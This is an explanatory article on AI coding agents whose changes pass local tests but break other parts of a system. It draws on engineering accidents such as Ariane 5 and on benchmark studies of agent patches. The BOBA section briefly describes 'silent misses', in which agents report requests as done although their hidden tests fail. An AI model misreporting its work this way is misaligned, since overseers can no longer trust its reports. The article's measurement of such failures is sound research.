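# AI outputs that pass local checks but cause harm in the wider system

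## How correct parts can make a harmful whole

A subtle failure is an AI output that passes its checks but causes harm in the larger system it becomes part of. The clearest cases come from software, where one can trace the damage line by line. A program's components call on one another, so a change to one can pass every test its author runs and still break another that the author never opened. The same can happen with a calculation, a summary or a plan when other work builds on it.

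Coding agents are AI systems that take a request in ordinary language, read a project's files, edit them, run the program and repeat until the job looks done. An agent often submits its work as a pull request, a proposed change that somebody reviews before it joins the main version of the program. A maintainer, a person responsible for the project, decides whether to merge it. A computer also runs the project's unit tests, short programs that call one function with known inputs and compare the result with the right answer. Programmers call it a regression when a change breaks something that worked before, and they keep old tests largely to prevent this. Unit tests and most code reviews are local checks, which examine one output or component and not everything that depends on it.

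An ordinary bug is a fault that a local check catches. If an agent writes a function that loses the last item of a list, a unit test with a three-item list fails, and the agent repairs the function before any user encounters the fault. A subtle failure passes the checks, either because no test covers the behaviour or because the behaviour does harm only in combination with something else. The difference depends on the checks as much as on the code, because adding the right test would make the same mistake an ordinary bug.

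A subtle failure does not need bad intent either. In sabotage, an AI system plants the flaw on purpose. In misuse, a person asks the system for something harmful. Here the person wants working software and the agent is, as far as anyone can tell, trying to supply it. The code may look identical in all three cases, so a reviewer who finds a harmful line cannot infer the intent behind it. The remedies differ, though. A company that fears sabotage has to find out what goals its model is pursuing, and a model that refuses harmful requests prevents some misuse. Neither measure prevents harm from a well-intentioned change to a function whose users nobody has listed.

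### A list of blocked accounts

Suppose a payment company keeps a list of blocked accounts. One function fetches the accounts from storage, sorts them, and returns them. Its description is "returns all blocked accounts", with no mention of order. Whoever wrote the function may have added the sorting to make the list easier to read.

Elsewhere in the program, a payment check looks up whether the payer's account is on that list. It uses binary search, which inspects the middle item, discards the half that cannot contain the account, and repeats, much as people look up a word in a paper dictionary. On a sorted list of a million items, this takes at most twenty inspections. The method is unreliable if the list is unsorted, because finding a number smaller than the wanted one no longer shows which half contains the wanted one.

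Someone now asks a coding agent to make the list function faster. The agent finds that sorting takes up much of the running time and that the description doesn't call for it, so it opens a pull request that deletes the one line that sorts the list. The function runs faster, and its unit tests pass. They block accounts 10, 20, 30 and 40, call the function, and check that it returns exactly those four, in any order. The tests for the payment check also pass, because they use their own small list, which a programmer typed in ascending order.

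Then account 40 tries to pay. Storage holds the accounts in the order the company blocked them, which was 40, 10, 30, 20. The list has an even number of places, so the search takes the lower of the two middle ones.

| Inspection | Places still in question | Old version: 10, 20, 30, 40 | New version: 40, 10, 30, 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 to 4 | Place 2 holds 20, too small: keep the right side | Place 2 holds 10, too small: keep the right side |
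| 2 | 3 and 4 | Place 3 holds 30, too small: keep the right side | Place 3 holds 30, too small: keep the right side |
| 3 | 4 | Place 4 holds 40: present | Place 4 holds 20, too small: nothing left, so absent |

Account 40 is in the first position, which the search discards after one comparison. The payment check therefore receives "absent" and lets the payment through.

The search also misses account 20. It inspects 10, moves right, inspects 30, moves left and finds no more accounts to inspect. It does find 10 and 30, so an engineer who tested the new version by hand with account 10 would see it correctly refuse the payment. Binary search reports an account as present only when it finds that exact number, so the change can never block an innocent customer, who would complain. It does let some blocked customers through, but they have no reason to complain.

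### What has to hold for the whole to be safe

Computer scientists had a precise account of this kind of mistake long before coding agents existed. Assume-guarantee reasoning describes each component by a contract (A, G), where A is what the component assumes about its surroundings and G is what it guarantees. Under the standard definition, given in *Pacti* (Incer, Badithela and colleagues, 2023), a component fulfils the contract if it delivers G in every environment that satisfies A. The contract requires nothing of the component in an environment that violates A.

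The harder problem is when such contracts add up, and Abadi and Lamport (1993), in *Composing Specifications*, worked that out. They insist that an assumption is not a constraint. The designer of a keyboard program may assume that nobody presses two keys at once, but the program cannot control anyone's fingers. Write E for what the whole system assumes about the outside world and M for what it has to guarantee. Write Eᵢ and Mᵢ for the assumption and the guarantee of component i. Their Composition Principle has these conditions:

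1. The guarantees M₁, …, Mₙ together imply M.
2. E and the guarantees M₁, …, Mₙ together imply every assumption Eᵢ.
3. Each component i delivers Mᵢ under the assumption Eᵢ.

If all of them hold, the system delivers M whenever the outside world satisfies E.

In the payment program, M is the requirement that no blocked account can pay. The list function guarantees a list of exactly the blocked accounts. The search guarantees a correct answer about whether an account is on the list, assuming the list is in ascending order. The payment check guarantees that it will refuse any account the search reports as present. Together these guarantees imply M, so condition 1 holds. Condition 3 also holds, since each component does its job both before and after the agent's edit. Condition 2 fails because the search assumes ascending order and no component guarantees it.

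Strictly speaking, condition 2 failed before the agent changed anything. The program was safe only because the old function returned a sorted list, which the written contract didn't require. The payment check had a hidden dependency, a reliance on another component's behaviour that no specification or test records. Unit tests check condition 3, and only for the inputs they try, so a project could have flawless unit tests for every component and still leave condition 2 unexamined.

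Even when everything is written down, the reasoning can fail because it is circular. Each component keeps its guarantee only if the others keep theirs. Abadi and Lamport show that this circularity is harmless when the assumptions are safety properties, meaning statements that something bad never happens. Suppose two devices are connected, and one never sends a 1 as long as it never receives a 2, while the other never sends a 2 as long as it never receives a 1. Neither number can ever appear, because one device would have to send first, breaking its guarantee while its assumption still held. Suppose instead that each device guarantees to send its number eventually if the other's number eventually arrives. A device that waits for the other's number before sending its own meets this guarantee, but if both devices wait, neither ever sends anything.

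In *Conjoining Specifications* (1995), the same pair concluded from this that someone who specifies a reusable component without knowing where others will use it must state explicitly what the component assumes about its environment. This is good advice, but probably no one could follow it completely.

### Hyrum's law

The doubt comes from Hyrum's law, an observation named after the Google engineer Hyrum Wright. It concerns APIs (application programming interfaces), the functions through which other programs use a component. According to Titus Winters (2020) in *Software Engineering at Google*, once an API has enough users, somebody will depend on each behaviour that users can observe, whatever the documentation promises.

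Winters's example is similar to the blocked accounts. A hash table stores each item at a place computed from the item itself, so items are quick to find but come out in an order that looks arbitrary. If apple, banana, carrot, durian and eggplant go in, durian may come out first and banana last. Most programmers know not to rely on that order, but some code does anyway, and its author may not have noticed. For example, a library may pack the items into a message that preserves their order, and the program that receives the message may come to depend on it. If somebody later improves the formula, to make it faster or to prevent an attack, the receiving program fails. Some programming languages now deliberately shuffle the order to prevent such reliance. According to Winters, some code uses the shuffling as an inefficient source of random numbers, so removing it would break that code. In *Hash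 ordering and Hyrum's Law*, eaftan remarks that even a giant warning in the documentation does not stop people from relying on the order.

A breaking change is a change to a component's interface or behaviour that can stop the code using it from working. The obvious ones alter the interface, for instance by renaming a function or removing one of its inputs, and a reviewer can spot them by reading the change. If Hyrum's law is right, a change can also be breaking when the interface stays the same, so an agent can break other code even if it follows the component's written description exactly.

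The law is a rule of thumb from a company where tens of thousands of engineers work on software meant to last for decades. A function with two callers has few hidden dependencies, and an engineer can look both callers up. Winters likens the law to entropy, something engineers can plan for and reduce but never eliminate, and accepts that clear promises give an API's owner some freedom to change it. Still, a single caller is enough to create a hidden dependency, as happened with the list function.

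### Accidents in which no part failed

Safety engineers know the same problem from spacecraft, chemical plants and ferries. In *Engineering a Safer World*, Nancy Leveson (2011) distinguishes component failure accidents, in which a part stops meeting its requirements, from component interaction accidents, in which every part meets its requirements but the interaction between them causes harm.

*The Role of Software in Spacecraft Accidents* (Leveson, 2004) summarises the most likely explanation for the loss of the Mars Polar Lander, though nobody knows the cause for certain. Sensors in the lander's legs produced a brief false signal when the legs unfolded. Engineers knew this and considered it normal, but the flight software requirements did not mention it. The software probably treated the signal as a touchdown and shut off the engines at a height of 40 metres, so the lander hit the ground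 at 22 metres per second. More reliable legs or a more reliable computer would not have helped, since both worked as specified. Leveson therefore treats reliability and safety as separate properties, because a part can reliably meet requirements that are wrong for the system around it.

The loss of the first Ariane 5 rocket, on 4 June 1996, shows in more detail how such a gap can survive a serious testing programme. According to the official inquiry, the Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996), Ariane 5 took its inertial reference system, the unit that measures the rocket's orientation and movement, almost unchanged from Ariane 4. Some of the unit's software aligned the instruments before launch. On Ariane 4, this software kept running for about 40 seconds after liftoff so that the launch team could restart a countdown quickly after a late hold, which they had done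 once, in 1989. Ariane 5 didn't need this feature, but the project kept it so that both rockets would use the same software. The Board presumed that the project thought it unwise to change software that worked.

One instruction in the alignment software converted a number related to horizontal velocity from a 64-bit format into a 16-bit one, which can hold nothing above 32,767. On Ariane 4 the number stayed below this limit with a margin. Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity five times as fast, and about 30 seconds after lift-off the number exceeded the limit and the conversion produced an error. The specification required any error to shut down the unit's processor, because the designers were planning for random hardware faults and had provided a backup unit. But the backup ran identical software and had shut down a fraction of a second earlier for the same reason. The main unit then sent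 diagnostic data, which the rocket's central computer processed as flight data. The computer swung the nozzles hard over to correct a deviation that had not occurred, and the rocket broke up.

Engineers had decided to leave the conversion unprotected. They had checked every operation that could cause such an error, found seven variables at risk and protected four. They left the other three alone because they had a target of 80 per cent for the processor's workload, and because they reasoned that physical limits or a large safety margin would keep those values in range. That reasoning was wrong for the horizontal velocity variable. The source code did not mention the justification, which left the assumption "essentially obscured, though not deliberately, from any external review".

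The supplier had tested the unit rigorously, under environmental conditions beyond those expected for Ariane 5. Nobody tested it with Ariane 5's trajectory, because the partners had agreed to leave the trajectory out of the unit's specification. Simulations of the complete flight included the trajectory but used software models in place of the two real units. The project had originally planned to include the real units but decided against it in 1992, partly because they were considered fully qualified at equipment level. The Board found the arguments for this decision technically valid but still considered it a definite risk. Investigators later reproduced the failure by running the unit's software in a simulation with the actual trajectory.

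In terms of the Composition Principle, the unit's guarantee depended on the assumption that horizontal velocity stays low for the first 40 seconds of flight. That assumption was true for Ariane 4 but not for Ariane 5.

It is debatable whether this was an interaction accident. The Board attributed the loss to specification and design errors in the unit's software, which suggests a faulty component. Leveson's 2004 paper points out that both computers shut themselves down as designed, and her column *Are You Sure Your Software Will Not Kill Anyone?* (2020) adds that the same software was safe on Ariane 4. Both descriptions fit the facts. If the specification had included the new trajectory, the unit would have violated it, a test would very likely have exposed the error, and the problem would have been an ordinary bug. Whether the fault lies in a part or in the combination of parts therefore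 depends on what the requirements specify.

In her 2020 column, Leveson also makes the much stronger claim that none of the hundreds of software-related accidents she has seen over 40 years came from a wrong implementation of correct, complete and safe requirements. This is probably too strong as a guide to software in general, because safety-critical projects test their code hard, so plain coding errors are less likely to survive and cause an accident. Her own 2004 survey also includes a Milstar satellite that ended up in a useless orbit after an engineer entered a wrong constant into a file, which is hard to blame on the requirements. The record does support the narrower claim that once a project has good local checks, a larger share of the remaining danger lies in what those checks do not cover.

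### Where local checks fall short

Often the person or agent doing the work lacks context. *The Test Suite Was the Incident* (Meiklejohn, 2026) describes automated tests that coding agents wrote in separate sessions. When an agent needed a test user, it reused an existing one, e2etester, added the data its own test required, and moved on once the test passed. Eventually five tests were using e2etester for five different purposes. A test of the app's recap feature then began to fail, although recaps worked, because the shared data now contained one more person. Each choice was reasonable for an agent working on one feature, but no session dealt with the shared data as a whole. In this case the damage was only a false alarm in the test suite.

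People in separate departments can do the same with far worse results. Leveson's book describes the capsizing of the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* off Zeebrugge, which killed 193 passengers and crew. The people who decided on the ship's design, the harbour, the cargo and the timetable each acted sensibly on the information they had, but they didn't know how their decisions affected one another's. After the Ariane loss, the European Space Agency tried to supply the missing context. ESA's *Ariane 501* (1996) announced that equipment makers would systematically tell the system's engineers how their units behave, including when they fail, and that the engineers would tell the equipment makers how the rocket would use those units.

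More context does not help when the requirement is missing. A test compares a program with a requirement, so it cannot reveal that the requirement is wrong or that nobody thought of it. This problem is more pressing with coding agents because users never write down much of what they want. DAPLab, a laboratory at Columbia University, attributes part of the trouble in *9 critical failure patterns of coding agents* (2026) to users describing their requests from what they see, while agents operate on the code. A user who asks for a faster payment page will not think to add that the list of blocked accounts must stay in order, since the order never appears on the screen. DAPLab also criticizes existing benchmarks for concentrating on unit tests, single requests or visual design, although an application's components have to work together.

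Some effects take time to appear. Winters estimates that reasonable life spans for code vary by a factor of about 100,000, from a few minutes to decades. Relying on the order of a hash table is fine in a script that runs once this afternoon. But if a program is used for ten years, something it depends on will probably change, and even a careful check on the day of the merge covers only the components as they are that day.

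In the blocked-accounts program, the number of missed accounts also grows with the length of the list. Binary search always finds the account on a list of one, but it misses two of the four accounts above. With 1,023 accounts in random order, it finds ten on average. The search can reach one place on its first inspection, two on its second, four on its third, and so on for ten rounds. It finds the account in a given place only if every comparison along the way sends it in the right direction. The chance is 1/2 for each of the two second-round places, and 1/3, 1/6, 1/6 and 1/3 for the four third-round places. The chances in each round add up to 1, so over ten rounds the search finds an average of ten accounts, and the other 1,013 can still pay.

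A drop that large would probably show up in the daily count of refused payments, if someone keeps one. The fault is harder to notice when the list is almost in order, because the search then usually misses only a few accounts and the system still refuses the rest.

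## Code changes that pass their tests and break other code

The blocked-accounts change is a hypothetical example. To find out how often real agents produce changes like it, someone has to review code that has already passed its tests. The obvious reviewers are the people who would have to maintain that code.

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 problems that users reported in 12 open-source Python projects. An agent receives one report and the project's code from that time, then writes a patch, a set of edits to the project's files. A program grades the patch with tests the agent cannot see. Some tests check that the problem is fixed. Others passed before the patch and must still pass, so the grading already covers regressions, at least in what those tests cover.

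METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, studied whether maintainers would accept patches that pass this grader. In its *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers reviewed 296 pull requests by AI agents. Two work on scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, one on Sphinx, which generates documentation, and one on pytest, which runs tests. The patches came from five models, the oldest being Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the newest Claude Sonnet 4.5. The maintainers were not told which pull requests came from AI, but METR concedes that they may have guessed, since AI code has recognisable patterns.

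Maintainers differ in strictness, so as a baseline METR mixed in 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these, so a single rejection is not proof of a fault. METR therefore reports a model's acceptance rate as a share of the human rate. If maintainers accept 34% of a model's patches, the model scores 50%.

On that scale, the maintainers' acceptance rate averaged 24.2 percentage points below the test score. Even after the adjustment, maintainers would reject roughly half of the passing patches. The gap ranged from 18 points for scikit-learn to 43 for pytest. Each project had one or two reviewers, so it is hard to tell how much of the difference between projects comes from the code and how much from the reviewers.

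### What the maintainers objected to

The maintainers gave a main reason for each rejection. "Code quality" meant that a patch was long-winded or ignored the project's conventions, which slows down the next reader but doesn't stop the program from running correctly. "Breaks other code" meant that the patch dealt with the reported problem but damaged something elsewhere. These patches had all passed the hidden tests, so they are subtle failures in the strict sense. "Core functionality" meant that the patch didn't properly solve the problem or had bugs of its own. Those patches had also passed the tests, so some of them would also do harm once merged.

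Claude 3.7 Sonnet's patches passed the tests far more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet's, but maintainers also found more core faults in them that the tests had missed. With Claude Opus 4, many patches that would have failed the tests with earlier models failed only on code quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved mostly on code quality. GPT-5 was clearly weaker on code quality than the Claude models.

So the 24-point gap includes patches that were badly written as well as patches that broke something, and it doesn't measure how often agents break code. The true rate could be higher than the gap. METR had to put the patches into old copies of the projects, where the usual automatic tests no longer ran, so the maintainers could find breakage only by reading. A maintainer who overlooked a hidden dependency would have accepted the patch.

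METR notes that each agent had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human contributor usually revises a pull request after the first review. Better instructions might remove many of the quality problems. But the maintainers ignored missing tests, which helped the agents. It is unclear whether the gap is growing. Acceptance rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores, but that estimate is shaky. It shrinks to 4.1 points, with a very wide margin of error, when METR counts only the models that led the field at their release. No model in the study is newer than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in September 2025.

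FrontierCode is a benchmark for newer models from Cognition, the company that makes the coding agent Devin. According to Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode*, more than 20 open-source developers built tasks from projects they maintain, spending over 40 hours on each task. Each patch is checked against hidden tests and a list of the maintainers' criteria, which covers regressions, style and conventions, according to *FrontierCode 1.1* by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress.

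Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) uses bigger projects and stricter criteria than the previous version, and its reference solutions change 67% more files and 89% more lines. A patch that fails a blocking criterion scores zero, and any other patch gets a weighted total of the criteria it meets. Claude Opus 5.5 fell from 54.6% on version 1.1 to 45.5% on version 2.0, and GPT-6 Astra fell from 53.3% to 42.8%. Four other models fell from between 47% and 50% to between 23.9% and 28.6%. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported a score of 49.1% for Claude Fable 5.2, the highest in its comparison.

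These scores show that the best public models still fall well short of what maintainers want, long after SWE-bench Verified stopped being a challenge. The scores include partial credit, so 49.1% doesn't mean that maintainers would merge half of the patches. A single score also doesn't show how many patches scored zero because they broke something. Cognition reports from its experience with Devin that models struggle to respect unstated constraints, which are much the same as hidden dependencies, and to anticipate the long-term consequences of their changes.

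### Agents compared with people

People often break other people's code, so it matters whether agents do it more often. *Safer Builders, Risky Maintainers* (Ferdous, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) compares agents and people on breaking changes to an interface. The study started with 7,191 pull requests by agents and 1,402 by people, all from open-source Python projects, and kept only the types of task that affect a program's structure. That left 60,324 patches, each of which is the change that one commit (a saved set of edits) made to one file.

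The detector reconstructs the code before and after each edit and parses both versions into syntax trees, which represent the code's grammatical structure. It looks for 17 patterns, such as a missing function or a changed parameter. Two of the researchers checked a sample of 94 flagged patches, and one confirmed 90 while the other confirmed 88. The table shows the share of patches with at least one potential breaking change.

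| Type of task | Agents | People |
|---|---|---|
| New features | 2.89% | 7.74% |
| Bug fixes | 2.69% | 5.32% |
| Performance improvements | 4.12% | 0.90% |
| Refactoring (reorganising code without changing what it does) | 6.72% | 4.36% |
| Chores (routine upkeep) | 9.35% | 4.95% |
| All of these | 3.45% | 7.40% |

Ferdous and colleagues conclude that agents are safer than humans at building code but riskier at maintaining it. Their performance row doesn't fit that conclusion, because they count performance work as building, yet the agents' rate there is more than four times the human one. The agent that deleted the sorting in the blocked-accounts program was also making a function faster.

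The result for refactoring is probably the most worrying, because refactoring is supposed to leave everything working as before, so a changed interface is less likely to be intentional. A developer who adds a feature may remove an old function on purpose and warn its users, and the detector would still flag the removal.

The overall comparison may make the agents look better than they are. The paper's figures work out to an average of about 36 patches per human pull request and about 5 per agent pull request, so people were probably doing larger jobs, which give more reason to change an interface.

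A flagged change may not break anything, because the detector works from syntax alone. It flags a renamed function even if nothing calls it, and it sometimes flags functions inside other functions, which outside code cannot reach. It also misses every change that alters behaviour but not the interface, such as deleting the line that sorts the blocked accounts. The researchers did not check whether the flagged changes had passed their projects' tests, so the reported percentages are not rates of subtle failure.

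The dataset also attaches a confidence score to each agent's pull request, but the scores give little help in deciding which ones need careful review. Almost all the scores were 8, 9 or 10, and potential breaks appeared in 3.94% of patches scored 8, 3.96% of those scored 9 and 3.16% of those scored 10. A reviewer who approved every patch scored 10 without careful review would have missed 458 of the 802 potential breaks at these three levels. The paper does not explain what produced the scores or exactly what they rate, so this is weak evidence about whether agents can tell when their own code is risky.

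### A sensible check in the wrong place

Rates reveal little about how a competent agent breaks something. *SWE-Milestone* (Deng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares some agents' patches line by line with the developers' own. The benchmark is mainly about damage that builds up over successive changes, but a few of the patches are instructive on their own.

One example comes from Apache Dubbo, a Java framework that lets a program call functions on another machine. When a call arrives, Dubbo uses a chain of components called resolvers to find a value for each of the function's parameters. Each resolver has an accept() method, which determines whether it handles a parameter, and a resolveValue() method, which produces the value. The last resolver is a fallback for parameters that no earlier one has accepted.

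The fallback resolver normally deserialises the value, turning the data that came over the network back into an object. The task was to skip this step when the parameter is a stream, a channel through which data keeps flowing. Both the developers and the agent added a check for streams, but in different methods.

In the developers' version, the check is in resolveValue():

1. The fallback resolver accepts the stream parameter, as it always did.
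2. Its resolveValue() method recognises the stream and skips the deserialising.
3. The framework then supplies the real stream.

In the agent's version, the check is in accept():

1. The fallback resolver recognises the stream and rejects the parameter.
2. No resolver comes after it, so nothing claims the parameter.
3. The framework never reaches the point at which it would supply the stream.

Three tests that had passed now failed. The agent's edit looks reasonable to anyone who reads only that file. If a resolver shouldn't process streams, it seems natural for it to decline them immediately. Earlier resolvers can safely do this because another one follows. But the last resolver has to accept whatever is left, and Deng and colleagues say the patch violates the chain's structural contract.

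Old tests caught the fault, so it would have been an ordinary bug for anyone who ran them all. On average, a Dubbo task in the benchmark has about one new test for the new behaviour and 6,924 old ones that must keep passing. An agent that runs only the new test learns almost nothing about the rest of the program, so some projects use a dependency map to pick out the old tests that a change could affect.

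Two patches to Nushell, a command-line program, did get past the tests. For one of them, the agent had to make the compiler report an error when the command "break", which ends a loop, appears outside a loop. The developers added a guard to the function that compiles the command, and exempted one known false alarm. The agent deleted the function that checks for a surrounding loop, removed the guards, and suppressed the error in every block of code. The tests still passed because a fallback in a different function raised the error. The program now depends on that fallback, much as the payment check depended on a sorted list, and a developer who later removes it as part of a cleanup will have no reason to expect trouble.

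In the other Nushell patch, the agent replaced a structured description of a data type in an error report with plain text. People can read the message as easily as before, but code that needs to respond to the type now has to extract it from a sentence.

### Writing a table that nothing can read

For *Characterizing the Failure Modes of LLMs in Resolving Real-World GitHub Issues*, Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave three models 100 problems from SWE-bench Verified, three times each, and manually examined all 243 failures among the 900 attempts. One failure involved Astropy, a Python library for astronomers. Astropy can save a table in a text format called reStructuredText and load it again later. A user wanted to save tables with extra header rows, for instance to show each column's units.

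Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed the method that writes the table, and the output was correct, but it didn't change the method that reads the table. The reading method skips a fixed number of lines at the top and treats the rest as data, so when a table has extra rows at the top for units and number types, it can read those as data too.

| Line of the file | Ordinary table | Table with extra header rows |
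|---|---|---|
| 1 | Horizontal rule | Horizontal rule |
| 2 | Column names: wave, response | Column names: wave, response |
| 3 | Horizontal rule | Units: nm, ct |
| 4 | First data row: 350.0, 1.0 | Number types: float64, float64 |
| 5 | Second data row: 950.0, 2.0 | Horizontal rule |
| 6 | Horizontal rule | First data row: 350.0, 1.0 |

The reader starts at line 4 in both tables. That line contains the number 350.0 in the ordinary table but the word "float64" in the new one, and the reader crashes when it tries to treat that word as a measurement. The developers' patch also changes the reading method so that it uses the number of header rows to find where the data begin.

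Every line that Claude wrote did what the user had asked for. But the reader depends on data starting on line 4, and the writer had always put them there until this patch. A test that saves a table and inspects the file would pass, so the test must also load the table to expose the mistake. The user might save a week's results and discover the problem only when somebody needs them.

Two other cases from Jiang and colleagues are similar. In one, Astropy was converting certain low-precision numbers to a higher precision when it should have left them alone. Claude wrote a rule that converts everything except numbers already in a decimal or complex format. This fixed the reported problem but also turned lists of true-or-false values into decimal numbers. The developers' rule converts only whole numbers.

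The other case comes from Django, a framework for building websites. The task was to add an option to all the classes that enforce rules on a database. The models updated the central classes but consistently overlooked one in a separate package for PostgreSQL, a database system. The resulting code works on the default database but fails on PostgreSQL, so a developer who tests only with the default settings will not see the failure.

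Of the 243 failures, 90 came from an incomplete or misguided repair, and only 17 came from not finding the faulty code because the agent looked in too few places or in the wrong layer of the program. In another 40, the patch was plausibly right and the hidden tests were too rigid. For example, a Django user reported one type of error and the agent handled it, but the hidden test also required handling a second type that wasn't in the report. Failure rates from hidden tests therefore include some patches that would have done no harm.

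### Upgrading a library

When an agent upgrades a library, it has to repair everything in its own project that depended on the library's old behaviour. Many of these dependencies are hidden. *Update from Hell* (Luo, He and colleagues, 2026) mentions an automated upgrade at Spotify that passed the existing checks and then failed for users after release.

They built a benchmark called DepBench from real upgrades. Many projects use a bot that proposes new library versions as pull requests. Usually a new version number is enough, but sometimes a person has to change the program as well. From 4,660 candidates of the second kind, the researchers kept 203 that met four conditions:

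1. The old project passes its checks.
2. With the new library and the hidden tests but without the repair, it fails.
3. With the new library, the hidden tests and the developers' repair, it passes.
4. With the repair and the hidden tests but the old library, it fails.

The second and third conditions establish that the upgrade breaks something and the repair fixes it. The fourth rules out tests that an agent could pass without upgrading. The agent receives only the old project and an instruction to upgrade.

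Luo and colleagues tested ten combinations of a model and a harness, the software that lets the model read files and run commands. GPT-5.5 in Copilot CLI did best, completing 100 of the 203 upgrades (49.3%), and Gemini 3.5 Flash in OpenCode did worst, completing 53 (26.1%). All ten combinations failed on the same 65 upgrades. The harness made a large difference, since GPT-5.5 completed only 70 upgrades in Claude Code. The researchers ran each combination only once per task, and newer models have since overtaken the ones they tested.

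Some failures were obvious, such as when the agent ran out of time, never attempted the upgrade, or left a project that would not install. The two most common labels are more relevant here. Of the 1,262 failures, 36.5% involved an incomplete migration, in which the agent updated some of the affected code and missed the rest, and 31.5% involved code that ran but behaved wrongly. These percentages are approximate because AI models assigned the labels, the two models that did the first round agreed only moderately, and one failure can carry several labels.

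A typical incomplete migration involved a library for GitLab, a service that hosts code. The library's new version changed the type of its IDs from "int" to "int64", which always has 64 bits. Agents using GPT-5.5 in two harnesses adopted the new type where the project calls the library. But they left a helper function deeper in the code that converted the IDs back to int, and the result failed the hidden tests. On most modern computers this would do no harm, because int also has 64 bits there. On a 32-bit machine, the conversion is safe only for IDs up to 2,147,483,647, much as the conversion in the Ariane rocket's software was safe only for small values.

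The example of wrong behaviour is more debatable. ArcadeDB is a database that uses a library called TinkerPop to run queries. Adding 1 to the largest 64-bit whole number gave a result in the library's old version but causes an overflow error in the new one. Both agents wrote code to restore the old behaviour, but the hidden test required the error. The agents' choice is defensible, because someone who worries about Hyrum's law might well want to protect users who rely on the old result. The maintainers had decided to follow the library, but the agents had been told only to upgrade, not which behaviour to keep.

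To reduce these failures, Luo and colleagues also tried giving the agent a page of general instructions to read the documentation for the right version, search the whole project for uses of the old interface, and rerun the checks after the last edit. With these instructions, GPT-5.5 completed 115 upgrades in Copilot CLI, up from 100, and 105 in the Codex harness, up from 99. The second gain is small enough to be luck. If both gains are real, some of the failures happened because agents didn't look for affected code they could have found.

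Results on a company's private code are similar. Snowflake's *Benchmarking Coding Agents at Scale* reports how agents did on 65 changes that the data company's engineers had already merged, with the agents' work graded by the tests that came with those changes. Agents passed 80% of trials on changes written only in Java and 55% on changes that spanned Java and C++. Changes that span both languages may also be bigger, which would explain part of the difference. The most successful agent solved 62 of the 65 tasks at least once in three tries, but a team that merges the first attempt doesn't benefit from the other two.

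### Code that works and lets an attacker in

A code change can pass its tests and leave every other component working but still do harm by opening a security hole. Ordinary tests cover the inputs a program is meant to handle, so they can miss a hole that an attacker finds by sending inputs no honest user would send.

Suppose an agent adds a download button to a website. The new function takes a file name from the request and returns that file from the user's own folder. The tests request "report.pdf" and pass. An attacker then requests "../anna/report.pdf". The two dots mean "go up one folder", so the function goes from the attacker's folder to Anna's and returns her report. The code relies on the request containing only a file name, and no other component ensures that it does.

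*Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measured how often agents make such mistakes. It introduced SusVibes, a benchmark of 200 feature requests from real open-source projects that grades each patch separately for function and security. An agent running Claude Sonnet 4 wrote working code for 61% of the requests, but code that was both working and secure for 10.5%. About five out of six of its working solutions had a security hole.

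That proportion may not hold for all software, because the researchers chose features that human programmers had also implemented insecurely at first. The tasks are therefore unusually easy to get wrong, and the result can't show that agents are worse than people. Claude Sonnet 4 also dates from May 2025, and later models may do better. FrontierCode 2.0 includes security patches among its tasks, but it combines all its results into one score. Zhao and colleagues tried adding hints to the request about the likely vulnerability, but this did not solve the problem, so a general reminder to write secure code is unlikely to be enough.

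## Undetected errors that later work builds on

Most of the changes described so far started from code that people had written and checked. When a user gives an agent a series of requests, the agent builds each new change on its own earlier work, including any mistakes that nobody noticed.

Suppose the payment company never discovers that its list of blocked accounts is out of order. It next asks the agent for a function that emails the fraud team whenever a blocked account tries to pay. The agent builds this on the existing payment check, which reports account 40 as absent from the list, so no email goes out when account 40 pays. The new function does what the company asked for, and its tests pass. The fraud team now gets few emails and may conclude that blocked customers have stopped trying to pay. The new function therefore repeats the original mistake and makes it harder to find.

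### Twenty requests in a row

Cuadron and Gupta (2026), in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, measured how often agents go wrong in this way. The two Amazon researchers built a benchmark, BOBA-Bench, from the histories of 140 open-source Python projects:

1. They searched each history for stretches in which the developers changed the program and its tests together. A stretch became a request if the new tests failed before the developers' change and passed after it.
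2. A Claude model described the required behaviour from the new tests, without seeing the developers' code.
3. Three models from different companies compared each description with the tests, and two of the three rewrote rejected descriptions until all three accepted the same text.
4. Twenty consecutive requests made a chain. The researchers kept a chain only if the developers' own code passed every hidden test at every stage.

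This produced 280 chains with 5,600 requests, about a fifth of them repeats from overlapping chains. The agent gets each request in a new conversation, along with the description and the code as it stood after the previous request. It can run the program and write its own tests. When it submits, a separate program runs the hidden tests for this request and all earlier ones, records the result, and issues the next request regardless of the result. The agent does not learn the result or that it is working on a chain. A silent miss is a request that the agent reports as done even though that request's hidden tests fail.

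Ten models attempted every chain eight times. Their results look very different depending on what counts as success.

| What counts as success | Result |
|---|---|
| A request taken on its own | 95% on average |
| A request inside a chain | 66% to 84%, depending on the model |
| A whole chain, judged by the final code | 39% to 67%, with an average of 51% |
| A whole chain with no silent miss or regression on the way | 28% to 56%, with an average of 39% |

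Claude Opus 5.5 did best on all three chain measures and Claude Opus 4.8 did worst.

Much of the drop from 95% to the second row comes from how the benchmark counts, rather than from a loss of ability. A request inside a chain counts as complete only if the agent also repairs any test from an earlier request that is still failing. A miss at request 5 therefore also counts against every later request until the agent repairs it. Over all ten models, 73% of requests ended with every test passing, 18% carried over an old failure without adding a new one, and about 9% introduced a new failure.

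### How a small failure rate compounds

Simple probability comes close to predicting the last row. If an agent fails each request with probability h, whatever happened before, its chance of completing n requests without a failure is (1 − h)ⁿ. In chains with no failure so far, the models failed at about 3% to 6% of requests. Over twenty requests this gives

- 0.97²⁰ ≈ 0.54 for the lower rate, and
- 0.94²⁰ ≈ 0.29 for the higher one.

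The measured scores run from 56% to 28%. When Cuadron and Gupta used each model's own rate, the formula overestimated every score by no more than 3 percentage points.

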